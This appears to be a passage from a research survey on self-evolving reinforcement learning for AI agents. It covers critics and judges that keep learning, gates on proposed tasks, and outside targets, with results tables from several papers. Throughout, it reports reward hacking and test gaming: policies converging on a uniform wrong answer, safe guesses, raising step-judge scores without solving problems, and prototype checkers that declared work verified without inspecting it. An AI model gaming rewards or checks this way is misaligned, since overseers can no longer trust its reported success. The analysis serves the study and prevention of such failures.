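The logarithm gives more weight to improvements near a perfect score. The critic's reward is 0.29 for raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95, but 0.05 for raising it from 0.10 to 0.15. Without this weighting, a critic would get little reward for finding the small flaws that keep a nearly correct attempt from succeeding.

To test whether the critic has to keep learning, one experiment froze it and left everything else unchanged. The scores below are for a 4-billion-parameter policy in four text-based environments: a simulated shop, a household game, a science simulator and a question-answering task with a search tool.

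| Environment | No critic | Frozen critic | Updated critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld (household) | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| SciWorld (science) | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| DeepSearch (search) | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

Policies trained with the frozen critic scored 5 to 14 points lower than those trained with the updated one, and in two environments they would have done better with no critic. In the shop, training with the frozen critic started well, then slowed and fell behind. Li, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a change in the policy's mistakes. They had another model diagnose failed attempts from early, middle and late training, and the main causes shifted in all four environments. The updated critic's advice changed too. In the shop, general guidance fell from 62% of its advice to 9%, while advice about a specific error rose from 13% to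 42%.

A frozen critic might do badly because the policy has changed, or because the critic never learned to give useful advice in that environment. By default the critic starts from the same base model as the policy, so freezing it seems to have prevented it from both learning the environment and adapting to the policy. A critic trained for a while and then frozen would be a better control. The scoring program also never changed, so ECHO provides evidence about outdated advice and only indirectly about outdated verdicts.

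A control in *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of timing. In its creative writing and role-play tasks, a model scores responses against a list of criteria. Every five training steps, an AI designer reviews recent responses, proposes changes to the scoring system and compares them on the same responses before adopting one. The control repeated the training with the final scoring system from the first step. Its role-play score was 60.6, compared with 65.7 when the scoring system evolved and 60.9 before any training. The difference in writing was small, with 56.3 for the control and 57.0 for the evolving system. The final scoring system was therefore a poor one to start with, at least for role-play. Three other language models graded these results, so the figures depend on their judgment.

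*EvoRS* also reports that fixed scorers gave the policy's responses increasingly similar scores as the policy improved. GRPO learns only from score differences within a group of responses, so such a scorer provides less and less guidance even if it never accepts a bad response.

### Training all three roles on desktop tasks

*RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of this view in computer use. It adapts the policy, the judge and the tasks together. The policy and the judge both start from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a vision-language model. The tasks come from OSWorld, whose human-written checkers decide whether each attempt succeeded. In every round, the policy attempts each of twelve tasks eight times.

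The judge rates single steps. It reads a summary of the earlier actions, the two latest screenshots and the action between them, and returns +1 for a good step or −1 for a bad one. It does this three times per step. The outcome of the whole attempt also counts as +1 or −1, and the two sources are added:

**policy's reward for a step = outcome + average of the judge's three verdicts**

The algorithm compares this reward with the rewards at the same step number in the other attempts. The outcome is a single number for thirty steps, so it shows whether the attempt worked but not where it went right or wrong. The verdicts help locate those steps.

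The same quantity trains the judge:

**reward for one verdict = policy's reward for the step × verdict**

Suppose the checker in the spreadsheet example correctly rejects the half-sorted table, but the judge approves the faulty sorting step in two of its three verdicts. The rewards table compares this step with one that received the same verdicts in a successful attempt.

| Outcome of the attempt | Policy's reward for the step | Reward for each +1 verdict | Reward for the −1 verdict |
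|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 + 1/3 = 1.33 | +1.33 | −1.33 |
| Failure | −1 + 1/3 = −0.67 | −0.67 | +0.67 |

In the failed attempt, the two approving verdicts receive negative reward and the disapproving one receives positive reward, so the judge becomes less likely to approve such a step. The average of the verdicts lies between −1 and +1, so it can change the size of the reward but not its sign, which the outcome sets. The checker therefore determines the direction of the judge's learning. If the checker accepted half-sorted tables, the same update would train the judge to approve them.

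This method has two weaknesses. First, a failed attempt usually contains many good steps, such as entering the right percentages, and the judge loses reward for approving those too. It can learn to tell good steps from bad ones only because good steps also occur in successful attempts. Second, the algorithm compares the three verdicts on a step with one another, so if all three agree, the judge gets no update from that step. A judge that always approves the half-sort would have to learn its mistake from other steps on which its verdicts vary.

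### Why the judge needs tasks of medium difficulty

Wang, Xie and colleagues give a mathematical reason for adapting the tasks as well. Let p₊ be the probability that the judge approves a step in a successful attempt, and p₋ the probability that it rejects a step in a failed one. They prove that with enough verdicts per step, the judge will almost surely score steps from successful attempts above steps from failed ones exactly when

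p₊ + p₋ > 1

The quantity p₊ + p₋ − 1 is one minus the sum of the two error rates, so this is the same requirement that the bracket be positive, applied to steps. With m verdicts per step, the judge ranks the two steps correctly with probability at least 1 − e^(−m(p₊ + p₋ − 1)²/4). For the three verdicts used in practice, this lower bound is only 53% even with a perfect judge, so the theorem is more useful for showing what to aim for than for predicting accuracy.

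Very hard and very easy tasks work against that aim. If the policy fails 95% of its attempts at a task, nearly all of the judge's reward comes from rejecting steps. A judge that rejects everything matches the outcome 95% of the time, but its p₊ is 0 and its p₋ is 1, so the sum is 1 and its verdicts carry no information. On a task that the policy almost always completes, the judge can do equally well by approving everything. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore update the judge only on tasks with a success rate between 20% and 80%. Tasks of medium difficulty also help the policy, though for a different reason.

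When a task falls outside that band, a smaller language model rewrites it, guided by a summary of the steps that the judge marked as mistakes. The policy then attempts the new version, and the system replaces the old task only if the new one passes a test:

- If the old success rate was above 80%, the new one must be lower but still above 20%.
- If the old success rate was below 20%, the new one must be higher but still below 80%.

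In one case, the policy failed all eight attempts to summarize revenue with a pivot table. The rewritten instruction specified which field belonged in the columns and which menu to open, and the policy then succeeded once in eight attempts. In another case, the policy always succeeded at copying a column to a new sheet. When the harder version also required renaming the column, it succeeded in five of eight attempts. Both conditions for accepting a rewritten task require some successes, which tends to exclude impossible tasks. A much stronger model completed 96% of the accepted desktop tasks at least once in 16 tries. The success rates come from the checkers, so a mistaken judge can suggest a useless hint but can't approve the resulting task on its own.

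### How much the moving judge contributed

Wang, Xie and colleagues added the components one at a time. All figures are percentages on desktop tasks, and the policy scores are averages of three evaluation runs.

| What training updates | Success on the 230 training tasks | Success on 139 held-out tasks | Judge's accuracy on single steps | Judge's accuracy in predicting outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
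| Nothing (before training) | 40.4 | 16.1 | 86.0 | 55.2 |
| Policy | 48.3 | 19.8 | 86.0 | 55.2 |
| Policy and judge | 49.6 | 20.0 | 88.7 | 57.6 |
| Policy, judge and tasks | 52.1 | 21.3 | 91.3 | 60.4 |

Training the policy with a fixed judge contributed 7.9 of the 11.7 points gained on the training tasks. Adapting the tasks added 2.5 and updating the judge added 1.3. On the held-out tasks, which cover Chrome and work that spans several applications, updating the judge added 0.2 points. Over three runs of 139 tasks, that's about one additional success in 417 attempts, far too few to count as evidence that it helped.

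The effect was larger in ALFWorld, the household game, where updating the judge raised success from 51.1% to 55.6% on familiar kinds of tasks and from 59.3% to 61.8% on unfamiliar ones. The judge had more room to improve there, since its accuracy on single steps started at 47%, compared with 86% on the desktop. A fixed judge may be adequate when it is accurate from the start and the run is short, which is roughly what defenders of fixed judges claim.

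The desktop judge did improve, reaching 91.3% accuracy, but this doesn't show that it adapted to the policy's changes during training. The test attempts came from the untrained policy, so they contain none of the new mistakes that retraining is meant to address. The correct answers for single steps came from a majority vote of a larger model from the same family. The judge also improved when a model from a different family supplied these answers and when another agent produced the attempts, so a quirk of one grader is an unlikely explanation. Nobody compared the frozen and updated judges on attempts from late in training, which would have tested directly for staleness.

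### Can the trained judge replace outcome checks?

Wang, Xie and colleagues also trained a policy on the optimized judge's verdicts alone, without outcome rewards, and report that it learned better than a policy trained on outcomes alone. They conclude that such a judge could let agents train on tasks for which nobody has written a checker. Their evidence consists of training curves, and they still recommend combining verdicts and outcomes in the reward.

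The judge in that experiment had already learned from verified outcomes, because OSWorld's checkers set the direction of its training reward. The later policy therefore still benefited from the checkers indirectly. The experiment shows that a judge can retain what it learned from checkers and pass it on in more detail, but not that it can acquire that knowledge without them or keep it current. If the outcome is removed from the formula, the reward for a verdict becomes the average verdict times that verdict, so the judge is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority verdict. J-Zero and Multi-Agent Evolve attempt to train judges without outside labels.

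The desktop tasks also relied on prepared checkers. Adding a hint to an instruction leaves the goal unchanged, so the old checker still works, but a new goal needs a new checker. Wang, Xie and colleagues wrote variants with their own checkers in advance for 47 of the 230 training tasks, for a total of 295 goals. The rewriting model could choose among a task's prepared goals and change the wording, but could not invent a goal. The renamed column in the example above was one of these variants. The growing number of accepted tasks is therefore weak evidence that the method would work with a proposer free to write any desktop task.

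Evidence also suggests that using a step judge as the only reward is risky. In *VeriGate* (2026), a policy trained only on a step judge's scores quickly raised those scores, but its share of correct final answers barely changed. The comparison used only hard problems, on which every method's accuracy stayed close to zero, so little real progress was possible, but it still shows that a policy can raise a step judge's scores without solving more problems. *VeriGate* therefore uses the step judge only when the outcome check gives no learning signal.

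### Where correct labels can come from

Retraining needs labels that are more reliable than the judge's current verdicts. *Cooper* takes them from reference answers, ECHO from the environments' scoring programs and *RLAnything* from OSWorld's checkers. Li, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a biased scoring program would train the critic to cater to its biases, and that the policy could learn them too.

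A second model can also supply labels, but then its errors matter. In *MagicGUI-RMS* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a specialized judge rates each action a phone agent takes, and GPT-4o reviews the verdict. The judge is then retrained on the cases where GPT-4o overruled it. After two rounds, the judge's accuracy on single steps had risen from 73.6% to 78.3% and the agent's from 74.1% to 78.6%. There was no run with a frozen judge, so it's unclear how much the retraining helped. GPT-4o is also an odd choice of corrector, because on the hard cases in the system's own test set it was right 33.5% of the time when working alone, compared with 66.7% for the judge. Its corrections may be more accurate than that, since it sees the judge's reasoning first, but the paper doesn't report how many were right.

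Even with reliable labels, a developer can choose not to keep retraining the judge. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used OSWorld's checkers to train a 4-billion-parameter judge, then froze it while the agent trained. Before deciding, this judge can have another model inspect the finished desktop, for instance to look for a slide without notes. Training raised the judge's agreement with the checkers from 73.7% to 82.0% on OSWorld. On two benchmarks outside its training, agreement rose from 73.5% to 77.5% for phone tasks and only from 61.5% to 62.8% for web tasks. Correct labels from one kind of software thus helped less elsewhere, which is a problem for a loop whose proposer moves on to new applications. *VeriCUA* compares only frozen judges as sources of reward, so it doesn't show whether further updates would have helped.

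If every training task has a trusted checker, developers can do without a learned judge. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a large computer-use model whose reinforcement learning relies on executable checkers. A learned judge is still useful for rating single steps and for recognising correct work that a strict program misses, like the 37% of right answers that Math-Verify rejected. It would be most useful on newly proposed tasks without a checker, but correct labels are hardest to get for those tasks.

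One option is to have people label a small sample of the agent's current attempts in each round and retrain the judge on those. Labelling for *OSReward* took 47 minutes per attempt. At that rate, labelling 96 attempts, the number that Xue and colleagues had people check per round, would take about 75 hours. None of these experiments measured how few new labels would be enough to keep a judge accurate as the agent changes.

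## The case for controlling which tasks enter training

A developer who cannot get correct labels for new tasks can instead keep tasks with unreliable verdicts out of training. Advocates of this approach argue that a loop's stability depends mainly on which tasks the gate admits and much less on how the judge scores attempts at them. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Survive or Collapse*, where they trained a proposer and a policy together and varied the gate and the rewards separately.

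Pu and colleagues object to the common habit of blaming a collapse on the reward. They found that bad tasks can score higher than good ones under a self-consistency reward, whereas one might expect attempts at bad tasks to score low under a sensible reward and teach the policy little.

### Running every program twice

In the main experiments, the proposer writes a Python function and an input, and the policy predicts what the program will print. One model with 4 billion parameters plays both roles under different prompts. The gate runs each proposed program twice and admits it only if both runs finish without error and print the same thing. With the gate off, every proposal the system can parse goes into training.

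Ordinary programs can fail this test. A Python program that prints a set of words, for example, can list them in a different order each time it runs, so it has no single correct output for the policy to predict.

The policy attempts each task 16 times and receives one of two rewards:

- The grounded reward is 1 if the answer matches the program's real output and 0 otherwise.
- The self-consistency reward is the share of the 16 attempts that give the same answer. If twelve attempts answer 7 and four answer 8, each 7 earns 0.75 and each 8 earns 0.25, even if 8 is correct.

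The proposer's reward is 1 minus the policy's success rate on eight further attempts, so harder tasks yield higher rewards. A grounded proposer's reward measures success against the program's real output, while an ungrounded proposer's reward uses the output the proposer itself supplied when it wrote the task.

Pu and colleagues ran seven combinations on Python and on a simplified twin task in a small artificial language for integer arithmetic. The last two columns give accuracy after training.

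| Gate | Proposer's reward | Policy's reward | Python | Twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
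| Off | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, every gated run succeeded and every ungated run failed. The gated runs also improved at two skills outside their training, predicting a program's input and writing code, while the ungated runs got worse at both.

The third gated run is the most surprising, because the policy reached 0.67 even though neither role's reward depended on the truth. The run did not collapse, contrary to the conclusion of the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) that collapse follows when either the gate or the grounding of the reward fails. It did use outside information, because the gate executes every program, which establishes that a correct answer exists without revealing it to the policy. The result therefore shows that a check on the task can sometimes replace a check on the answer, but it does not show that a loop can work without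 any check.

### Why agreement is easiest on bad tasks

When a program is valid, attempts that trace the code correctly all produce the same output, while mistaken attempts tend to produce different ones, so rewarding agreement often rewards the right answer. If the program is broken or ambiguous, tracing the code does not produce a common output, but attempts can still agree by giving the same stock answer.

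Suppose six of the 16 attempts at such a program give the answer "None" and the other ten all give different answers. Each "None" earns a reward of 6/16, or 0.375, and each of the others earns 1/16, or about 0.06. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1.29 and −0.77, so "None" becomes more common in the next round and earns more. Once all 16 attempts give it, each earns the maximum reward of 1. The rewards no longer differ, so training on that task stops and can't move the policy away from "None".

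The policy can then start answering "None" on valid programs too, where that answer also earns full reward as long as every attempt gives it. In the ungated Python runs with a self-consistency reward, the gap between the policy's reward and its real accuracy reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, which means its answers were almost perfectly consistent but almost always wrong. Giving more weight to high-reward tasks would have made this worse.

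Runs with a grounded policy reward failed on Python for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer filled the training pool with programs whose output depended on random ordering, the display of decimals or side effects. Such a program has several possible outputs and only one is recorded, so a correct prediction is partly luck. This explains why the policy stopped learning. It explains less clearly why accuracy fell from 14% to under 1%, since a model that Rad and colleagues trained on uninformative verdicts ended about where it had started.

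### A proposer that knows the answer

When the policy was rewarded for self-consistency and the gate was off, the collapse came sooner with a grounded proposer than with an ungrounded one. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the grounded proposer writing cleaner, better-formed programs, on which the policy's answers can come to agree most quickly. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their other claim, that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks.

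A simpler explanation, based on the reward formulas, may be that training pushes the policy and the grounded proposer toward the same failure. If the true output is 8 and every attempt answers 7, the policy earns 1 because its answers agree, and the proposer earns 1 because they are all wrong. Both earn the most on tasks where the policy gives the same wrong answer every time. An ungrounded proposer is rewarded when the policy disagrees with the proposer's own claim, which is a much less reliable way to find such tasks.

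The evidence for the paradox is limited. Both Python runs ended near zero, so they differ only in how quickly they got there. On the twin task, the run with the grounded proposer ended higher (0.38 versus 0.18). With the gate on, a grounded proposer did no harm in either domain.

### The objection from the twin task

Pu and colleagues built the twin task to test whether quirks of Python had caused the collapses. Its expressions combine 15 operators and two integer variables, as in MAX(x, ADD(y, 3)), and every valid expression has exactly one integer result. The language is new to the model and has no decimals, random orderings or side effects. The gate admits an expression only if it evaluates without error at 25 test points, which mainly excludes division by zero.

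Ungated runs with a self-consistency reward fell well below the starting score here too, so Python's quirks cannot be the whole cause. But the ungated runs with a grounded policy reward did not collapse, ending at 0.50 and 0.58, close to the starting score of 0.53. The claim that no reward is enough without a gate therefore holds for the Python experiments but not in general.

Pu and colleagues reply that the artificial language serves the same purpose as the gate, because it cannot produce an ambiguous answer. That is reasonable, but it changes the claim to say that a grounded reward needs tasks with definite answers, and that a gate is one way to get them. The twin task also leaves little room to show that gating helps when the judge is already correct. Its test has 150 expressions, so the difference between 0.58 without the gate and 0.60 in the weakest gated run is three expressions.

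Tasks with definite answers don't guarantee success either. *PhysEvolve* (2026) examines a self-play system that generates questions about a simulated physical world and gives partial credit for answers close to the right one. When the policy had to predict what would happen next, its average reward was 0.373, although none of its answers in 100 rounds was exactly right. It had learned to give safe guesses, such as reporting that objects were not moving. The fault lay in the reward. A check for repeatable answers would not have helped, because the simulation already supplied a correct answer to each question.

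### How much leakage a loop tolerates

Real gates are imperfect, so Pu and colleagues also tested leaky ones. Each Python program that failed the check still entered training with a fixed probability, the leak rate, and they tried seven rates from 0% to 100%. Both roles had ungrounded rewards, the combination that depends most on the gate.

Trouble appeared in the training data at much lower leak rates than in test scores. A 5% leak raised the gap between the policy's reward and its real accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on held-out problems of the same kind only fell from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak, but it dropped to 0.004 at 40%.

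A broader average, which included easier and different kinds of problems, hid the collapse. At a 40% leak it was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that only at a 70% leak. A developer who compared the average with its starting value would have missed the problem, but would have seen it by comparing the average with that of the strictly gated run, which reached 0.619.

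These leak rates are the share of bad proposals that get in, not the share of training tasks that are bad. If 80 of every 100 proposals failed the check, a 5% leak would admit four bad tasks alongside 20 good ones, so 17% of the admitted tasks would be bad. A 40% leak would admit 32 bad tasks, raising that share to 62%. The tolerable leak rate therefore depends on how often the proposer writes bad tasks, which can change during training.

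Pu and colleagues note that the collapse came well before Rad and colleagues' noise threshold would predict, and they attribute this to feedback through the proposer. The comparison is loose because the threshold applies to wrong verdicts on attempts, not to the admission of bad tasks.

They also tested whether a small leak is safer once the policy has become stable, by introducing a 5% leak after 150 strictly gated steps. Accuracy stayed close to that of the strict run until step 400, but by step 450 it was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. This is surprising because the same leak applied from the start had lowered accuracy by less than one point. Either a late leak does more damage, for reasons nobody has explained, or single runs vary too much for the exact thresholds to be reliable.

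### The gate can starve the loop

Usable tasks became scarce under the strict gate. Late in training, only about 0.7% of proposals entered the pool, or roughly one of the 128 produced at each step. In the run with grounded rewards for both roles, the policy learned quickly for about 160 steps while new tasks kept arriving. It then improved more slowly on stored tasks and stopped improving after about step 440.

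Loosening the gate did not help, as the share of usable proposals stayed flat up to a 20% leak and rose only in runs that had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that the shortage comes less from the validity check than from the requirement that a task suit the policy's current ability. They suggest improving the curriculum or periodically adding tasks from outside. A strict gate can therefore prevent a collapse but still leave the policy with too little to learn from.

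### A gate for desktop tasks

Running a program twice is an easy and nearly complete test of whether its output is repeatable. Written mathematics questions can't be tested this way, so *Questioning the Questions* (2026) trains the policy itself to recognise and reject invalid ones. A desktop task to tidy up a sales table opens the same workbook every time, but the instruction doesn't define what counts as tidy. A gate for desktop tasks therefore has to establish that the instruction, the starting state and the checker fit together.

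The *CUA-Gym* pipeline of Wang and colleagues builds all three from one task description. Its generator agent prepares the starting state and a correctly finished example on separate virtual machines. Its discriminator agent writes the checker. The discriminator can inspect the state of both machines but cannot see the generator's scripts. Wang and colleagues call this separation an information barrier.

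The barrier addresses a problem that arose in early prototypes, in which the discriminator could read those scripts. It wrote checkers that simply declared a chart verified, or that awarded points because a file existed without opening it. The pipeline now accepts a task only if five conditions hold:

- The script for the starting state runs without error.
- The script for the finished example runs without error.
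- The checker gives the finished example a score of 1.
- The checker gives the starting state a score of 0.
- The checker contains none of six forbidden shortcuts, including the two above.

If a condition fails, the discriminator explains why and the generator revises its scripts. The pipeline discards the task after five failed rounds. One task was to store an optimistic and a pessimistic set of figures in a workbook, but the generator's example used the pessimistic figures for both. The checker gave this example, which was meant to be correct, a score of 0.65 instead of 1, and the generator fixed it in the next round.

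Models from different developers then filter the tasks by voting on whether each is clear, feasible and hard to cheat. In a second filter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each task several times, and both the checker and a vision-language model score the results. If both scores are always zero, the pipeline removes the task as probably impossible. If the two scores disagree too much, it sends the checker back for revision. The vote removed about 3,100 tasks and the trial attempts another 1,278, or about 12% of the tasks that had met the five conditions.

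Each accepted task costs about 43 cents in computing and model fees. Wang (2026), the project's lead author, reports in *We Spent a Year Building Verifiable Training Tasks for GUI Agents* that experts with doctoral-level training produced only three to five tasks a day by hand. Most of them were already using a coding agent to draft and debug the checkers, which gave the team the idea of automating the whole process.

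In training runs on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 of these tasks, reward and benchmark scores rose together, without the separation that Pu and colleagues saw. The two final models also improved on WebArena, whose websites were not in the training data, from 40.8% to 44.5% and from 54.0% to 56.0%. Wang credits the information barrier for the absence of reward hacking, but there was no comparison run without the barrier or the filters. The pipeline also produced its tasks before training began, so no proposer could adapt to the policy or to weaknesses in the gate. The results show that gated desktop tasks are useful for training, but they do not establish that a gate keeps a self-evolving desktop loop stable.

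### What a desktop gate lets through

The five conditions test the checker on two states, one untouched and one correct. Most failed attempts end in between. In the spreadsheet example from the start, a checker might test only whether the new column of shares is in descending order. It would give the finished table a 1 and the original workbook a 0, because the original has no such column. It could meet all five conditions and still accept a table in which the agent had sorted only that column, so that the percentages no longer match their regions.

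The checker for one published *CUA-Gym* task accepts a wrong answer. The task asks the agent to pad employee numbers with zeros to five digits, so that 42 becomes 00042. The correct formula is `=TEXT(A2,"00000")`. The checker searches for five zeros in a row anywhere in the formula, so `=TEXT(A2,"000000")` also passes, although it produces the six-digit number 000042. An agent that used it in every row would receive full marks. The checker also doesn't check the original employee numbers, so an agent could change them without losing a point.

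The trial attempts can expose such gaps only if Claude makes the relevant mistake and the vision-language model detects it. A strong model will rarely pad to the wrong length, but a weaker policy in training might, and would then be rewarded for it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their checkers inspect only the final state, so an agent that deletes a file and recreates it gets the same score as one that edits it carefully. Their 94 imitation web applications also leave out logins, network delays and server failures, so a task can pass every check in the imitation and still poorly represent the real application.

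In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how often executable checkers go wrong on desktop tasks. They ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the checkers' verdicts with those of a language model that had examined each attempt. They attributed errors in 76 of the tasks to the checkers, even though the underlying inspection programs had passed their software tests. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of the 76. After repairs of this kind, the checkers matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 other attempts, compared with 95 for a language-model judge. Executable checkers are therefore a better basis for a gate than a language-model judge, but they can still be wrong when their inspection programs pass software tests.

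Gates also exclude good tasks. Wei and colleagues left 17 tasks out of their benchmark because no program could fully check them. Some depended on layout, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects two boxes. *CUA-Gym* removes tasks that Claude never completes, which eliminates impossible tasks but also possible ones beyond Claude's ability. A policy trained only on the remaining tasks gets little practice in visual work and none on tasks too hard for Claude.

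Even a valid task may still teach little. In *Echoverse*, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues argue that pipelines can now produce practice environments in bulk, so the limiting factor is what each environment contains, including how much of the real application's behaviour it reproduces. Wang similarly concluded that writing good tasks became the bottleneck once the checkers and environments worked. The team has not yet found a way to generate many long, difficult tasks that resemble expert work.

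## The case for bringing in tasks and texts from outside the loop

Gating removes bad tasks without supplying good ones, and Pu and colleagues' gated runs ran short of usable tasks. Researchers who favour outside material think this is what normally happens in a closed loop. They argue that the proposer, policy and judge, which often start as copies of one model, can only rearrange what that model already knows. In their view, the loop then stalls or degenerates unless something external guides it, such as unsolved problems, human-written examples or documents.

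### Learnable information

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) give this view a formal basis in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*. They argue that a loop keeps improving only if each round's data contains more learnable information than the last, meaning structure the model can absorb and reuse. A page of random digits has none because it has no pattern, and a thousand copies of one easy sum have almost none because the pattern is trivial.

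The definition comes from data compression. To describe some data X briefly, one can write down a predictive model P and then record whatever P fails to predict:

total length = length of P + average of log(1/P(X))

P is the model that gives the shortest total within a fixed limit on size and computing time. Its length measures the learnable information, and the second term measures what still looks random. Tasks that are far too hard therefore have little learnable information and a lot of apparent randomness. Because P is limited, a large model may be able to learn structure in data that is only noise for a small one. Liu, Qi and colleagues estimate the learnable information by training a model on the data and adding up how much its prediction error on each piece of text falls between the first encounter and the end of training.

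Liu, Qi and colleagues applied this measure to Absolute Zero, a system in which one model writes and solves small Python tasks. Over several rounds of self-play with a 3-billion-parameter model, the learnable information in the tasks fluctuated instead of rising. This is weak evidence for adding outside material, because no run added any. They also acknowledge that learnable information need not be useful for the tasks people care about.

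A more basic objection is that AlphaZero became a very strong player of Go and chess by playing against itself, with only the rules supplied. The theory allows for this because proposing and checking can be much easier than solving, so a loop can turn what once looked random to the policy into structure it has learned. Two of the paper's three recommendations therefore concern the loop itself. They are passing the policy's improvements back to the proposer and judge, and letting the model's size or reasoning time grow. The third is having the proposer search for outside material that suits the policy's current failures. The paper argues that a fixed collection of texts would not be enough, because the loop would train repeatedly on the same material.

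### Steering the proposer with unsolved theorems

The most detailed test of outside targets comes from formal mathematics, where Bailey and colleagues developed Self-Guided Self-Play. They start with 3,323 target theorems, mostly existing mathematics problems machine-translated into Lean. In each round, the policy attempts every target eight times. For each target the policy has never proved, the proposer reads the statement and writes a simpler, related theorem meant to help prove it. The policy attempts that theorem eight times too, and Lean checks all the proofs. The policy then learns from its correct proofs of any theorem it proves in at most half its attempts.

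A third model, the Guide, scores each proposed theorem, and the proposer's reward is a product:

**proposer's reward = (1 − solve rate) × Guide's score**

The first factor favours hard theorems. It drops to zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the round. The Guide starts from the same base model as the other two roles. It rates the theorem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and gives a redundancy mark of 1 if the theorem has unnecessary premises. These ratings combine into

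Guide's score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of zero. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero.

Suppose the policy proves a proposed theorem in two of eight attempts, and the Guide gives it a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundancy. The reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. A harder theorem that the policy proves only once in eight attempts might have a relevance of 5 but a tangled conclusion with a complexity of 3, so its reward is 0.875 × 0 = 0. If the reward were a sum instead of a product, the proposer could still have earned something from difficulty alone.

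### What the targets and the Guide each add

Bailey and colleagues counted the share of targets that the policy had proved at least once and fitted a curve to project where that share would level off. The projected ceiling was 7% higher than for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets without a proposer. They then removed parts of the system:

| Run | Proposer reads targets | Guide | Proposer keeps learning | Outcome |
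|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Projected ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | No | Yes | Projected ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Worse than both runs above, better than ordinary training |
| No targets | No | No | Yes | No better than ordinary training |

The last row is the best evidence for bringing in outside targets. Lean's verdicts were reliable in that run, and the proposer wrote many theorems of suitable difficulty, but training on them did not help the policy prove more targets. However, none of these loops was fully closed, because the policy also practised on the 3,323 targets in every run, including ordinary training. The result therefore shows that undirected proposals added nothing to a good set of outside problems, but it doesn't show how a loop without such a set would have performed.

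The Guide added less than the targets did. Its 1.6-point advantage is only slightly larger than the 1.1-point uncertainty of the fitted ceiling, though the full system was also ahead throughout the actual run. The Guide had a much clearer effect on the proposals. Without it, over 80% of the proposed theorems ended in convoluted either-or conclusions, compared with under 10% of the targets, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The policy could prove more of these theorems than of those written under the Guide, but it proved fewer targets. Freezing the proposer is a simpler way to prevent this drift, but the policy soon mastered what the frozen proposer could write and ran out of useful practice.

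After 6.3 million generated attempts, the 7-billion-parameter policy had proved more of the target theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family did with four attempts at each. The comparison is uneven because the small model trained on those same theorems and got credit for any it proved even once in roughly 200 rounds of eight attempts. The result shows what long, directed practice on a fixed list can achieve, but it is weak evidence about which model would do better on new theorems.

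Targets also failed to help when the policy's answers became too uniform. Bailey and colleagues tried the system with CISPO, a training method related to GRPO. The policy soon made nearly the same attempt every time, so it proved most theorems either always or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, and the projected ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without a proposer. Computer-use systems trained with GRPO may therefore need an extra term in the objective to keep the policy's attempts varied.

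### How much guidance came from people

People shaped the Guide's standards in Self-Guided Self-Play. During a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues checked the generated theorems for flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions to give flawed ones lower scores. The final rubric explicitly penalises either-or conclusions, so their near-absence from the full system's theorems mainly shows that the proposer learned to follow the rubric. The number of targets proved is better evidence of whether the Guide helped, because the rubric doesn't measure it, and the Guide's advantage on that measure was small.

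The Guide is also frozen, so it carries the same risk as a frozen judge. The average score it gave started high and stayed high, which could mean that the theorems remained useful or that the proposer had learned to write theorems that look useful to the Guide. Bailey and colleagues expect a frozen Guide to fall short on the hardest problems. They suggest training it on the loop's history, with high scores for theorems that soon led to a proof of their target.

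*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) uses a more direct test of relevance. Teacher models break a hard problem into smaller ones, and student models attempt the original with and without the solved smaller problems in context. The breakdown counts as useful only if it raises at least one student's accuracy. This takes more compute than having a model judge relevance, but a proposer can't pass the test just by writing something that sounds relevant.

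### Smaller sets of targets and the risk of copying

Two coding experiments suggest that far fewer targets can steer a proposer. In *GASP*, Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) used as targets 146 programming problems that earlier training runs had never solved. Their proposer reads one target and writes an easier problem that the policy solves 30% to 70% of the time. It then writes a harder version of that problem without seeing the target, so it can't copy the target. The trained policy solved 33.7% of new problems within 20 attempts, against 31.2% for Absolute Zero, which has no targets.

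Across three runs, the policy also solved 11 of the 146 targets at least once in 100 attempts, while Absolute Zero solved none. The policy solved only three to six targets in each run, and often could no longer solve them at the next checkpoint. Jana and colleagues found that the proposer often borrowed a target's story instead of its underlying idea. It did turn one target, about a character in iron armour crossing a grid of magnets, into a cleaner problem about connected spaces in a maze. However, the system doesn't check that a stepping stone leads toward its target.

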